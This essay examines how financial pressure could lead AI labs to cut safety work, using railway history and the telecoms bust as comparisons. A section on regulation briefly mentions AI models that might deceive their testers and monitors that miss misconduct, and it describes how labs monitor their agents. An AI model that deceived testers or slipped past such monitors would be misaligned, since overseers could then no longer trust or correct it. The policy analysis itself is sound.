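| Type of work | Does it earn or protect revenue? | How easily could a lab cut it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that customers or laws require | Yes, since the lab may be unable to sell without them | With difficulty |
| Screening customers' requests for misuse | Yes, by keeping products on sale | With difficulty |
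| Monitoring of training and of the lab's own agents | Only by preventing expensive incidents | Partly, by covering less |
| Outside evaluators | A little, through customers' trust | Easily, but people would notice |
| Long-term research | Rarely | Easily |

Legal requirements protect the safety work they name from being cut. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several American states now require labs to publish descriptions of their safety practices. A lab would find it awkward to drop a test it had told the public about. But a duty to describe safety practices does not set a minimum budget, and Anthropic itself thinks transparency is no longer enough.

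Monitoring relies mostly on computing and very little on human labour. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's systems checked more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. Other systems review finished work and flag around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. Dismissing the human reviewers would save very little. A lab that wanted to spend less would monitor fewer tasks or use a cheaper model to do it, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

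OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards at three stages. OpenAI confines models to isolated environments during research, tests and monitors them during internal use, and guards against misuse by customers after release. Only the safeguards after release directly affect a product that customers pay for, but the July break-in at Hugging Face gave OpenAI a commercial reason to pay for the earlier ones too.

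Testing also has cheap and expensive parts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people or models try to provoke bad behaviour. Once a fixed test exists, running it on a new model costs little. Looking for unforeseen problems takes skilled people and may find nothing, so it is more vulnerable to budget cuts.

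Outside evaluators cost little compared with training, and ending a publicly announced arrangement with them would attract attention. OpenAI, for example, has named the four organisations that began working inside the company in November. Long-term research is easier to cut, because a lab that stopped studying how to control much more capable models would save the salaries immediately without making its current products worse.

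A lab that needs cash gains less from cutting the computing used for that research, because most of its computing payments are fixed. Even if Anthropic could avoid paying for any of its safety research computing, it would save about $1.2 billion a year at the first-half rate, less than 2% of the $70.7 billion due in the next twelve months.

A lab that is short of chips has a stronger motive to cut the computing it gives to safety research. By Kahn's figures, the $580 million of computing for safety research could have served about a quarter more customers. In a slump, when demand falls and chips sit idle, that motive disappears. The lab would then be more likely to cut spending on safety researchers' salaries, and the researchers who remained might have more computing than before.

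### Should customers or capability research pay?

A lab that wants more computing for safety, and cannot buy more chips, must take it from its customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two. The lab divides its computing into shares for capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*), with

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

At the starting split of 50%, 5% and 45%, Gan assumes the same 18 months of rapid progress and 75% chance of catastrophe as in the model of three racing labs.

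Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, that reduces all later danger. At any moment the danger is

(*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the risk of having a model of the current capability in use, and *k* is the risk of making it more capable. Extra computing has diminishing returns. Halving capability research cuts its speed by only 29%, and by the same rule, a lab that gave up a sixth of it to monitoring would slow by about 9%. Half of all safety learning happens without any dedicated computing, for example from studying models already in use. As a result, tripling safety's share speeds up learning by only a little over a third.

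A regulator tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, but it cannot delay any advance by more than 12 months, and it must limit how much service customers lose. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months.

If labs take computing for safety research from customers, those customers immediately get less service, but AI arrives on schedule. If labs take it from capability research, safety researchers have more time before each advance, but the world spends longer with each dangerous model. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips that will become available when capability research is finished.

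The answer depends on how many of those chips could then serve customers. The table shows how much danger each source removes for each unit of service lost:

| Chips freed when research finishes | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| All can serve customers | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| None can serve customers | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The lab should take the extra computing for safety from serving customers if more than 63.5% of all computing would serve them after research finishes. Otherwise, it should take some from capability research as well. In the main case, all the chips freed when research finishes can serve customers, so the extra computing comes from the customers' share. That share falls from 45% to about 35%, and safety's rises from 5% to nearly 15%. If the lab does more of the safety research early, when the knowledge protects against more of the future danger,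 the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

These results depend heavily on the starting split. If capability research takes more than about 64% of computing, taking computing for safety from it causes less delay than taking it from customers. Gan estimates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing goes to uses other than serving paying customers, which would mean that the computing for safety should come from capability research. But that 73% includes safety research and the company's own use of its models. Gan also gives a range in which customers account for up to 38%, which would leave 62% for everything else, just below the 64% threshold.

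The amount of extra safety research also matters, because the more computing customers have already lost, the more they miss the next unit. If the regulator could take about a third of the value of customers' service, drawing the computing from capability research instead would cause a smaller loss in every case.

Gan's model has one lab, no prices and no debts, and the financial pressures at a real lab would complicate the choice. Cutting customers' share of computing from 45% to 35% would remove 22% of their capacity. If revenue fell in proportion while the bills stayed fixed, the lost revenue would exceed the 15% operating margin that Anthropic earned in the third quarter before share-based pay and donations. The lab could raise prices to recover some of it. Taking the computing from capability research instead would not reduce sales at first, but a rival might get ahead. So fixed payments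 discourage a lab from taking computing from customers, and competition discourages it from taking computing from capability research, but neither pressure protects safety research.

Gan found that a regulator loses little by fixing each share of computing before knowing how productive safety research will be, provided that safety research does not also advance capability. A lab or government could therefore set a minimum share for safety while money is plentiful. The minimum would stop a lab from moving chips from safety research to other work, but it would not protect safety research from a fall in the lab's total computing.

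### Donors and governments

Outside money pays for safety research at universities and nonprofits, but it may not be a reliable safeguard against cuts at the labs, because some of the largest donors hold shares in those labs. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded AI safety for many years, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, also invested.

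The labs' founders and staff are another source of safety funding. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has already recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, held about 26% of the company after its reorganisation in October 2025. It promised $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI. Only part of this money will go to safety.

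Suppose a donor holds $1 billion of a lab's shares and gives away 5% of their value each year, or $50 million. If the share price falls by 60%, 5% is only $20 million. To keep giving $50 million a year, the donor would have to sell 12.5% of the remaining shares each year. If credit contracted and pushed down AI shares, donations could fall just as labs were dismissing researchers who needed new funding. Donors can avoid this by selling some shares while prices are high and keeping the proceeds in safer assets, which Anthropic's public listing makes easier.

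Safety research has already lost a major donor to a financial collapse. The Future Fund, paid for by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave grants for AI safety and other causes until FTX failed in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned, and some recipients later had to return money. FTX had also bought about 8% of Anthropic for $500 million. The bankruptcy managers sold that stake in 2024 to repay FTX's creditors, who came ahead of any charity.

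Government funding depends less directly on share prices. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, grew out of a taskforce that began in 2023 with £100 million of public money. A government can keep funding such a body through a slump, and could hire researchers laid off by the labs. But tax revenue would fall in a deep slump. The £100 million is also less than a quarter of what Anthropic's safety research appears to have used in computing alone in six months.

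## Railway booms, credit crises and safety equipment

A government can also protect safety work by making it compulsory. In March 1893, the US Congress ordered railroads to fit safer brakes and couplers, just as a financial crisis was bankrupting many of them. British railways had no such law during their long slump after 1845.

### British railways, bought in instalments

British railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and August 1845, and promoters proposed more than 1,200 new lines in 1845. Most of the new companies sold part-paid shares (Campbell 2010, *Leveraging the British Railway Mania*). An investor paid a small deposit and promised the rest in instalments, which the company demanded, or "called", as it built the line.

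When the average new company listed in 1845 began trading, it had collected only 6.2% of the full price of its shares. The buyer of a £100 share had paid a deposit of £6.20 and still owed £93.80. If investors valued the fully paid share at £107, the part-paid share was worth £13.20, more than double the deposit. At a value of £93, the holder had lost the whole deposit and owed slightly more than the fully paid share was worth. Campbell found that buyers in 1845 gained an average of 107% on the first day of trading, and would have gained about 7% if they had paid in full.

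By the end of that year investors had paid £15.6 million of the £158.0 million they had promised to 186 new companies, enough to finish 18 or 19 of them. Anthropic's commitments also start small, with about 8% of the $900.9 billion due in the first year. Like the lab, the shareholders had promised to pay later, and like the lab's suppliers, the railway companies built relying on that promise. But a shareholder could sell the share to someone who took over the remaining instalments, while a lab has no comparable market for its computing contracts.

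When the calls came, many shareholders sold one share to pay the instalment on another. In the week of a call, the share concerned fell by an average of 9.7% relative to the market. Some holders would have saved money by giving up the share, because the instalment was more than the share would be worth afterwards. Even so, a year later only about 15% of the money due on such calls was still unpaid. So construction continued for years after investors had lost their enthusiasm:

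| Year | Miles in service | Yearly revenue per mile | Railway investment as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,536 | £3,470 | – |
| 1846 | 3,142 | £3,300 | 5.7% |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £2,870 | 6.7% |
| 1848 | 5,127 | £2,560 | 4.7% |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £2,080 | – |

Mileage and revenue figures in *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) imply that the network grew by 161% between 1845 and 1850 while its total revenue grew by only 56%. Promoters had told investors that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and earn £2,000 a mile each year. The lines typically cost 50–100% more and earned £1,000–1,500 a mile each year. An index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Odlyzko attributes the losses much more to the promoters' forecasts than to the accounting frauds that made the period notorious.

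### What British railways cut

The companies cut construction first. In October 1848 several leading railways announced that they would not go ahead with much of their planned building. They also cut dividends, which a company can do without defaulting. Shareholders had supplied most of the money, so they took most of the losses, and the major lines kept running.

It is harder to tell whether the companies also cut safety. Parliament debated a run of accidents in April 1853. Hansard, the official record, includes a coroner's jury's verdict on three deaths in a derailment near Bolton. The jury blamed excessive speed, an old engine and defective track, and feared that other railways had the same dangerous "system of economy". FitzStephen French, a member of Parliament, said that companies had paid so much for land and parliamentary approval that they could not employ enough staff and still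 reward their shareholders.

The Board of Trade, the government department that inspected railways, investigated 76 accidents from 1853. It attributed 32 of them to excessive cost-cutting and poor discipline, according to The Spectator in April 1854. That category is too broad to show how many accidents more money would have prevented, because rich companies can also have careless staff.

Directors denied that they were neglecting safety. Samuel Laing, speaking for the railways in the same debate, said that only one of the 39 million passengers in the first half of 1852 had died from causes beyond his own control. He also suggested that companies could afford expensive safety experiments if the government made their property more secure, which suggests that money did affect safety. The Spectator's *Progress of Railway Prosperity* reported that deaths of all kinds on the railways then fell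 from 306 in 1853 to 223 in 1854, although traffic was growing. If low revenue was making the railways more dangerous, other improvements outweighed it that year.

The link between cost-cutting and danger is clearer in a case from just before the boom. In late 1842, after shareholders complained about low dividends, the North Midland Railway cut its wage bill and replaced experienced drivers with new ones. In a fatal collision a few weeks later, one of the trains had a driver with only three weeks' experience as a driver. The Board of Trade publicly blamed the directors, and the company eventually hired more experienced staff and gave its crews more rest. The pressure came from shareholders who wanted income, so companies can make this kind of cut without pressure from lenders.

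The Board relied mainly on publicity. It could stop an unsafe line from opening, but Hansard records Lord Stanley, a government minister, telling the House of Lords in March 1853 that it could not stop traffic afterwards or compel a company to follow its advice. Stanley worried that detailed rules would let companies escape liability for accidents. But liability did less to deter companies when the victims were poor. A speaker in the Commons debate said that after one collision a man received £3 for the death of his wife, while a lady in the same carriage received £5 for damage to her dress.

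Some safety equipment spread before the law required it. Railways had commonly kept trains apart by waiting a few minutes between them, and a Board of Trade inspector investigating a collision near Bangor in 1856 called a five-minute gap inadequate. With the electric telegraph, staff could hold a train until they heard that the line ahead was clear. According to Hansard, the principal railways were telegraphing the departure of trains by 1865, and the government told Parliament that it saw no need for a law. Parliament did not require proper spacing of trains and automatic brakes on passenger lines until 1889, after a runaway excursion train killed about 80 people near Armagh in Ireland. The slump of the 1840s was long over by then, so it cannot explain most of the delay.

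### American railroads and their bonds

American railroads relied much more on bonds, often to build through thinly settled country where traffic might not cover the interest for years. Jay Cooke & Company, one of the country's leading banks, agreed to sell bonds for the Northern Pacific, a planned line from the Great Lakes to the Pacific coast. When investors bought too few, the bank lent the railroad its own money. The bank failed on 18 September 1873, and the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days in the panic that followed. American companies laid more than 7,000 miles of track in 1871 but fewer than 2,000 in 1875.

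Many of these lines were dangerous from the start. As Aldrich explains in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, thin traffic and high wages led companies to save on construction and labour, so they built poor track with few signals. American trainmen died at work at a rate of 8.5 per 1,000 in 1889, twice the British rate. They stepped between moving freight cars to join them with a link and pin, and ran along the roofs to turn each car's brake by hand.

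Inventors were working on both problems. Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler in April 1873, five months before Cooke's bank failed, and George Westinghouse had already built an air brake for passenger trains. But Westinghouse did not have a version that worked on long freight trains until about 1887. The panic of 1873 may have made railroads slower to experiment, but even without it they could not have bought a working brake for those trains at the time.

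Railroads began fitting the new equipment after 1888, partly because it made their workers more productive. Preventing deaths saved them little money. Aldrich estimates that a worker's death cost a railroad perhaps $200 before Congress changed the liability rules in 1908. At that rate, the deaths of the 310 trainmen killed coupling cars in 1893 cost the industry about $62,000.

### The Safety Appliance Act

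The U.S. Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act on 2 March 1893. From 1 January 1898, every car in interstate traffic had to have couplers that joined on impact and that workers could release without stepping between the cars. Every train needed enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed from the locomotive. Each violation carried a fine of $100.

Two other clauses gave railroads reasons to comply. Under the first, injured workers no longer lost the right to sue just because they had stayed in the job knowing that the equipment was illegal. The second let a railroad that had fitted enough power brakes refuse other companies' cars that lacked them. Railroads constantly exchanged cars, so a company that put off buying brakes risked losing business with its neighbours.

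According to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), railroads generally opposed safety laws in the 1880s because of the cost. But states were passing conflicting rules, and by 1891 almost everyone involved agreed that something had to be done. Frontier labs have likewise asked for rules that bind all their competitors.

The timing was bad for the railroads. The Philadelphia and Reading had failed in February 1893, and the Northern Pacific, Union Pacific and Santa Fe followed before the end of the year. By mid-1894, railroads operating nearly a quarter of the country's track were in receivership, meaning that court-appointed managers ran them while creditors' claims were settled.

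### How much did hard times delay the equipment?

The Act let the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, extend the deadline "for good cause". Nine days before the deadline, the Commission gave the railroads that had applied two more years and required them to report every six months on the equipment they had fitted (*Extension of time to comply with sec. 1 and 2*, in the government's Monthly Catalog). In December 1899, railroads asked for another year, again citing the expense. Unions sent representatives to the hearing, and the Commission allowed only seven months (*Application of railroad companies for further extension of time*, Monthly Catalog). Full enforcement began on 1 August 1900, 31 months after the original deadline.

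The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety* attributes the postponement to hard times, when railroads could not afford to take unequipped cars out of service. That is plausible, but railroads had also complained about cost when business was good, and the economy was recovering by December 1897. The hard times gave them a better argument for a delay that some would have wanted anyway.

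Debt alone did not stop the Northern Pacific railroad from buying brakes. By 1891, two years before its second bankruptcy, it had fitted air brakes to at least three quarters of its freight cars. Its long mountain grades probably gave it a strong commercial reason to install them.

Bankruptcy could even make safety spending easier. Courts let receivers take out loans that would be repaid before the old bonds, so a new lender who paid for equipment did not have to share the benefit with existing bondholders. This removed much of the debt overhang that Myers described. The best test would use the railroads' half-yearly reports to compare safety equipment on railroads in receivership with that on solvent railroads that ran similar trains.

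Less than 8% of railway equipment had automatic couplers in 1889, according to *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes*. Figures in *Railway Equipment* show that by June 1903, 98.5% of locomotives and cars had them, but only 81% had train brakes. The law explains part of the difference, because it required automatic couplers on every car but only enough brakes to control each train. In 1903 Congress required brakes on at least half the cars in each train, and the Commission raised the minimum to 75% in 1905 and 85% in 1910.

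McDonald's figures for accidents while coupling and uncoupling cars give these rates:

| Year | What was happening | Deaths per 1,000 trainmen | Injuries per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | Act passed, panic begins | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | Depression | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1896 | Depression | 0.96 | 39.6 |
| 1899 | Deadline extended | 1.01 | 28.3 |
| 1901 | Act fully in force | 0.78 | 11.4 |
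| 1904 | Traffic much heavier | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | Recession | 0.70 | 11.1 |

The injury rate fell by 60% between 1899 and 1901, as the final deadline passed, and stayed low, which is good evidence that the equipment worked and that the law made the last railroads install it sooner. The death rate is weaker evidence, because it had fallen most before the Act took effect and was back above its 1899 level by 1904. McDonald notes that railroads also became better at reporting accidents, which would hide some of the improvement.

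The depression probably caused much of the sudden fall in 1894, as railroads ran fewer trains and hired fewer beginners. Aldrich found that American workplaces often became more dangerous in booms, when companies ran their equipment to the limit and took on new workers. Deaths of American trainmen from all causes fell from 8.5 per 1,000 in 1889 to 6.5 in 1895, then rose to 7.4 in 1901 despite the new couplers and brakes. A credit contraction in AI could likewise reduce immediate danger, because labs would train fewer new models, but it could also delay the safety work needed for the next boom.

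The extension still did harm. If the 1901 injury rate had applied from January 1898, about 6,300 fewer trainmen would have been injured and about 100 fewer would have died. This assumes that every railroad would have met the original deadline and that the equipment accounts for the whole improvement, so the delay probably did less harm than these figures suggest.

### What AI regulators could and could not copy

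When Congress required automatic couplers in 1893, railroads had already used them for years, and an inspector could see whether a car had one. No comparable device exists for an AI model that might deceive its testers. Monitoring comes closest, and a regulator could require labs to monitor a minimum share of their AI agents' work and raise that share over time, as the Commission did with brakes. Monitoring uses a lot of computing, so labs short of money would have a reason to plead hardship. But an auditor who confirmed that a lab monitored 85% of its agents' work would still not know how much misconduct the monitor had missed.

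The clause about refusing unequipped cars may be easier to adapt to AI. Cloud companies could refuse to supply labs that had not passed an outside safety review, and the law could protect them from breach-of-contract claims. This would work better than a small fine, but a heavily indebted cloud company would be reluctant to turn away a customer whose payments it needed.

Trainmen also had advantages that the potential victims of AI lack. They knew who was in danger, belonged to unions that lobbied for the law, and could cite the Commission's accident statistics, first published in 1889–90. The harm was terrible but local, and each accident provided evidence that might help prevent the next. An AI catastrophe might injure people in many countries who had never used the model, and a government that waited for comparable statistics might act too late.

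Railway track lasted for decades. British passengers made 63 million journeys in 1849 and 111 million in 1854, so lines that had ruined their first investors could still earn money to pay for better signals. AI chips, by contrast, lose much of their value within a few years. After an AI bust, the buildings and power connections would remain useful, but a lab that postponed its safety work until business recovered might have to pay for new chips as well as the safety work.

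American railroads took almost seven and a half years to comply fully with the Act. In the scenario Gan used, the period of rapid AI progress lasts only 18 months if labs race, so even the 31-month extension would be too long. Railroads kept using the dangerous cars during that extension. A regulator that gave a struggling lab more time could instead let it keep selling its existing models but forbid it to train a more capable one until it complied.

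## The telecoms bust and what it did to research

Telecoms companies employed far more researchers than Victorian railways had, so the bust that began in 2000 is better evidence of how a credit contraction affects research. Carriers, the companies that run telephone and data networks, had borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable. When they cut their spending, their largest supplier, Lucent Technologies, soon got into trouble too. Lucent owned Bell Labs, where scientists had invented the transistor.

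### How carriers paid for the fiber

Congress opened local telephone markets to competition in 1996, while engineers were learning to send many signals down one fibre by giving each its own colour of light. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that the boom and bust make sense only in light of such changes, which made the industry's future very hard to forecast.

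New carriers had little revenue, so many sold junk bonds, which pay high interest because the borrower is more likely than most to default. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* (2001) describes how Winstar, a start-up that sold wireless connections, relied on junk bonds and seven rounds of preferred shares. According to Noam's *Fundamental instability* (2006), Wall Street analysts tended to judge a carrier's progress by physical measures such as miles of fiber. A carrier could therefore impress investors by borrowing to lay more cable, even if no one used it.

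Equipment makers also lent to their own customers, a practice called vendor financing. Lucent offered a carrier a loan or guarantee to win its order, the carrier spent the money on Lucent's equipment, and Lucent reported a sale. By September 2000 Lucent had promised its customers $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, or 28% of that year's revenue, according to Lucent Technologies' *Annual Report 2002* (2002). Tunguz, a technology investor, puts vendor financing at $3.1 billion for Nortel, Lucent's Canadian rival, and $2.4 billion for Cisco.

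Carriers justified the debt by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a figure that came largely from the carrier WorldCom. Andrew Odlyzko and a colleague estimated in 1998 that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the claimed rate but only eightfold at the estimated one.

Noam reports that annual investment in long-distance networks grew by 29% a year from 1996 to 2001, more than tripling. Some carriers were using less than 10% of their fiber, and circuit prices fell by 50–70% a year between 1998 and 2003. If prices fall by 60% in a year, traffic has to reach two and a half times its previous level to keep revenue steady. If traffic only doubles, revenue drops by 20%, but the interest a carrier owes on its bonds stays the same.

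### From carriers to suppliers

| Company | Business | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Winstar | Local carrier | Bankrupt in April 2001, after borrowing about $700 million from Lucent |
| Global Crossing | Undersea and long-distance fiber | Bankrupt in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion |
| WorldCom | Long-distance calls and internet traffic | Bankrupt in July 2002 with debts of $41 billion |
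| Lucent | Equipment | Revenue fell from $28.9 billion in 2000 to $12.3 billion in 2002 |
| Nortel | Equipment | Revenue fell from about $30 billion in 2000 to about $11 billion in 2002 |

The small carriers failed first. Reuters' *Winstar Files for Bankruptcy, Blames Lucent* (2001) reports that Winstar missed about $75 million of interest payments, then sued Lucent for $10 billion, accusing it of breaking their financing agreement and forcing the bankruptcy. eWeek reported that Lucent had extended Winstar $2 billion, nearly three times what Reuters says it actually lent. A carrier that had planned its network around the full amount would have been in trouble as soon as its supplier stopped lending.

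Global Crossing and other carriers had sold capacity to one another, which let each report revenue even when little money changed hands overall. WorldCom had recorded billions of dollars of running costs as investments, which made it look profitable. Its bankruptcy was then the largest in American history.

Bad loans to customers cost Lucent $1.8 billion in its 2001 financial year and $765 million in 2002, about a tenth of the $26.0 billion it lost on its continuing businesses in those years. Lucent attributed the fall in sales mainly to carriers cutting or delaying their investment, and much less to customers' poor credit. Vendor financing made the bust worse, but Lucent would have been in serious trouble even without it.

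Lucent then lost its own access to credit. It had been selling some of its customer loans to a special-purpose trust, but could not sell any more after rating agencies downgraded Lucent in February 2001. By September 2002, all five borrowers whose loans the trust still held were in default. The following month, Lucent cancelled an unused $1.5 billion credit line because it expected to breach the covenants. A company that counts an unused credit line as part of its reserves, as Anthropic might with its $14.8 billion line, could lose that line in the same way.

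### What Lucent cut

| Year to September | Revenue ($ billion) | Research and development ($ billion) | Share of revenue | Capital spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 28.9 | 3.18 | 11.0% | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 21.3 | 3.52 | 16.5% | 1.4 |
| 2002 | 12.3 | 2.31 | 18.7% | 0.4 |

Research and development spending rose in the first year of the slump, partly because Lucent had just bought other companies, and then fell by 34% in the second. Over the two years it fell by 27%, far less than revenue or capital spending. Research and development's share of revenue rose throughout. Safety's share of a lab's computing can likewise rise while the amount of computing used for safety falls.

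Most of that money went to product development. Long-term research staff fared worse. AP's *Bell Labs struggles to regain its glory* reported in December 2002 that Bell Labs had 500 people in "core" long-term research, down from 1,000 in 1999. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (2001) found that the number doing basic research in the physical sciences had fallen from about 110 to about 60 in a few years.

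Some of these researchers had kept their jobs but changed employers. Lucent had decided in July 2000, before the worst of the slump, to spin off its chip business, Agere, which took about a third of the physics group. Lucent also sold its optical-fiber business, which took another 50 people. That sale is harder to separate from the slump, because it brought in $2.1 billion when Lucent badly needed cash.

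Lucent dropped products that its largest customers did not want. It bought Chromatis, a developer of optical equipment, in June 2000 and abandoned the whole product line within about a year. It also shelved an optical router that used 256 tiny mirrors to steer beams of light, because carriers short of cash were not buying such advanced equipment. It kept its work on the next generation of wireless networks and its equipment for large carriers.

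The remaining scientists had to work more closely with Lucent's business units, and AP described new "relationship managers" who coordinated this. Cherry Murray, who ran physical science research, said Bell Labs now studied atomic physics for its possible value to communications, not for its beauty. One physicist told Physics Today that nobody had time for work with "much more than a five-minute horizon". The magazine noted that people who spoke in front of a press officer were more cheerful than those who spoke alone.

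Federico Capasso, Bell Labs' vice president for physical research, told *Physics Today* in 2001 that the Agere spin-off was "a terrific opportunity". He moved to Harvard in 2003 and later said that companies could not afford medium- and long-term research outside their own business, according to the magazine's article *The Bell Tolls for Bell Labs*.

AT&T made similar cuts without going bankrupt. In January 2002 it let go about 200 scientists, nearly half of the core research staff at its own laboratory, according to The Star-Ledger's *Talent leak drains AT&T think tank* (2004). Many leading researchers who had kept their jobs then left too. An AI lab that dismissed half its safety researchers might also lose some of the rest.

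Bell Labs was shrinking long before the bust, however, and the bust probably sped up a decline that competition had already started. The lab had 300 to 400 physical scientists in the late 1970s, when its parent was a monopoly that could pay for research out of telephone bills. IBM and Xerox also cut back their research. Bell Labs kept shrinking long after the bust. A former president of the lab believes its staff has fallen to nearly half of the 1,200 it had between 2013 and 2021, according to IEEE ComSoc's *After Bell Labs*.

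### Did networks become less reliable?

Most customers of bankrupt carriers kept their service. WorldCom continued to run its network while it reorganized, because a working network was worth far more to its creditors than idle cable. When the European carrier KPNQwest shut down much of its network in 2002, internet traffic mostly took other routes, probably in part because there was a glut of fiber.

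Customers of some smaller companies did lose service. NorthPoint, which sold fast internet connections, shut down in March 2001, cutting off about 100,000 customers. That December the bankrupt Excite@Home disconnected about 850,000 AT&T customers after its creditors demanded better terms, and AT&T needed several days to move them to its own network. If a neocloud went bankrupt, its creditors could do the same to an AI lab whose contract they thought was too cheap.

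These cases concern companies that closed or broke off a contract, so they do not show whether surviving carriers neglected maintenance. Rose linked airlines' profits to their accidents, but there seems to be no similar study linking telecoms carriers' debts to their outages. American carriers had to report large outages to the federal regulator throughout the period, so researchers could try to match those reports to the companies' accounts.

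### Cheap cable and fewer owners

Global Crossing had spent well over $10 billion on its network, but a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of the reorganized business for $250 million in 2003. According to Caslon, an Australian research site, the satellite company Iridium had invested around $6 billion in its network, and private investors bought it out of bankruptcy for $25 million.

The new owners could charge low prices and still make money, because they did not have to repay the original lenders. Companies that needed a lot of capacity benefited. By 2005 Google was recruiting people to acquire unused fiber, and YouTube started that year.

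Competition among carriers and suppliers declined. SBC, a regional telephone company, bought AT&T in 2005, and Verizon bought what remained of WorldCom soon afterwards. Lucent merged with its French rival Alcatel in 2006. By then Lucent had 29,800 employees, down from 153,000 in 1999, according to Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*, though spin-offs account for part of the fall. Noam expected this pattern to last. Networks cost a lot to build and very little to run, so competitors cut prices until the weaker ones fail, and the few survivors gain more control over prices.

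The bust hardly slowed the use of telecoms. Noam found that long-distance, data and wireless traffic kept growing at double-digit rates even as carriers halved their investment. But the bust probably did slow research. Carriers had stopped buying the most advanced equipment, and Noam writes that telecoms research "withered". Some scientists took their research to universities, Microsoft and Google.

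AI safety research might not move so easily. A physicist who leaves a company can usually continue the same research at a university with similar instruments, but a safety researcher who leaves a lab loses access to its unreleased models, which may be the ones that most need study.

### When borrowed money makes a bust worse

Internet companies such as online shops raised most of their money from shareholders. When Pets.com closed in November 2000, nine months after its public share sale, its shareholders bore nearly all the loss. Such companies had little debt, but they still failed because they were losing money and could not sell more shares. Their failures did less damage to lenders than those of telecoms companies. Noam cites The Economist's estimate that the telecoms crash was ten times bigger than the dot-com crash.

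Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015), in *Leveraged bubbles*, looked for the same difference across whole economies, using data on 17 countries from 1870 to 2013. They counted a boom in share or house prices as a bubble if inflation-adjusted prices rose more than one standard deviation above their trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years. They sorted the bubbles by whether bank lending had grown faster or slower than usual during the economic expansion. For each group, they measured how much lower national income per person was five years after a recession began than at the same point after recessions that no bubble had preceded. Their estimates allow for differences between countries and for conditions such as inflation and interest rates.

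| Bubble in | Growth in bank lending | Shortfall since 1870 (percentage points) | Shortfall since 1948 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Low | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Shares | High | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Houses | Low | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Houses | High | 8.5 | 7.5 |

Biljanovska, Gali and colleagues (2026) say the study found that output falls by more than twice as much when rapid credit growth accompanies a boom. That fits the housing figures since 1870. But rapid credit growth made the loss of output only about 1.7 times as large for housing since 1948, and about 1.5 times as large for shares since 1870. None of the figures for shares since 1948 is statistically distinguishable from zero. Only 7 of the 37 recessions in that period that followed a bubble in shares alone involved a financial crisis.

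The study by Jordà and colleagues is weak evidence about telecoms because it counts loans from banks and similar lenders but not bonds. They call the American dot-com bubble unleveraged, even though carriers sold huge amounts of junk bonds during it. Their method would also miss much of the borrowing for AI, which comes from bond investors and private credit funds. Because the study measures national income, it cannot show what happened to research.

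### How close is the comparison with AI?

In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, compared Nvidia to Cisco and argued that AI companies were building far more than their customers would need. Nvidia rejected comparisons with the failures of the telecoms bust. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, take a middle position, calling AI a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They think large chip suppliers' revenue supports much of their value, but see signs of a bubble in some AI labs, application companies, and speculative data-centre projects. They warn that the danger would grow if AI investment came to depend heavily on debt.

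Vendor financing is the closest parallel. Broadcom's backstop for Anthropic's chips could cost it up to $29 billion, more than three times what Lucent had promised all its customers, though Broadcom is a much stronger company. Suppliers have also bought shares in labs. But Lucent lost far more from the drop in orders than from bad loans. If labs and cloud companies stopped ordering chips, suppliers could suffer badly even if every customer paid its debts.

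Most of the companies borrowing for AI are stronger than the telecoms carriers that failed. Many of those carriers had little revenue when they borrowed. Most hyperscalers are very profitable, and Anthropic has enough cash to cover its commitments for more than two years. Some neoclouds look more like the old carriers. Lenders can also misjudge a borrower's strength. WorldCom had an investment-grade credit rating until about two months before it went bankrupt.

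Demand is the best reason to doubt the comparison. Carriers had miles of unused fiber, while Anthropic has been paying extra for short-term computing because it doesn't have enough long-term capacity. But demand for telecoms kept growing too, and carriers failed because prices fell faster than traffic grew. If competition halved the price of AI services in a year, a lab's customers would have to use twice as much for its revenue to stay level, and its fixed commitments would not shrink.

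A frontier lab also combines two roles that separate companies held in telecoms. Like a carrier such as Winstar, it owes fixed payments for capacity, and like Lucent, it employs people to do research that may not pay for years. Winstar's bankruptcy did not directly cost any Bell Labs scientist a salary, but a frontier lab pays its computing bill and its safety researchers out of the same revenue.

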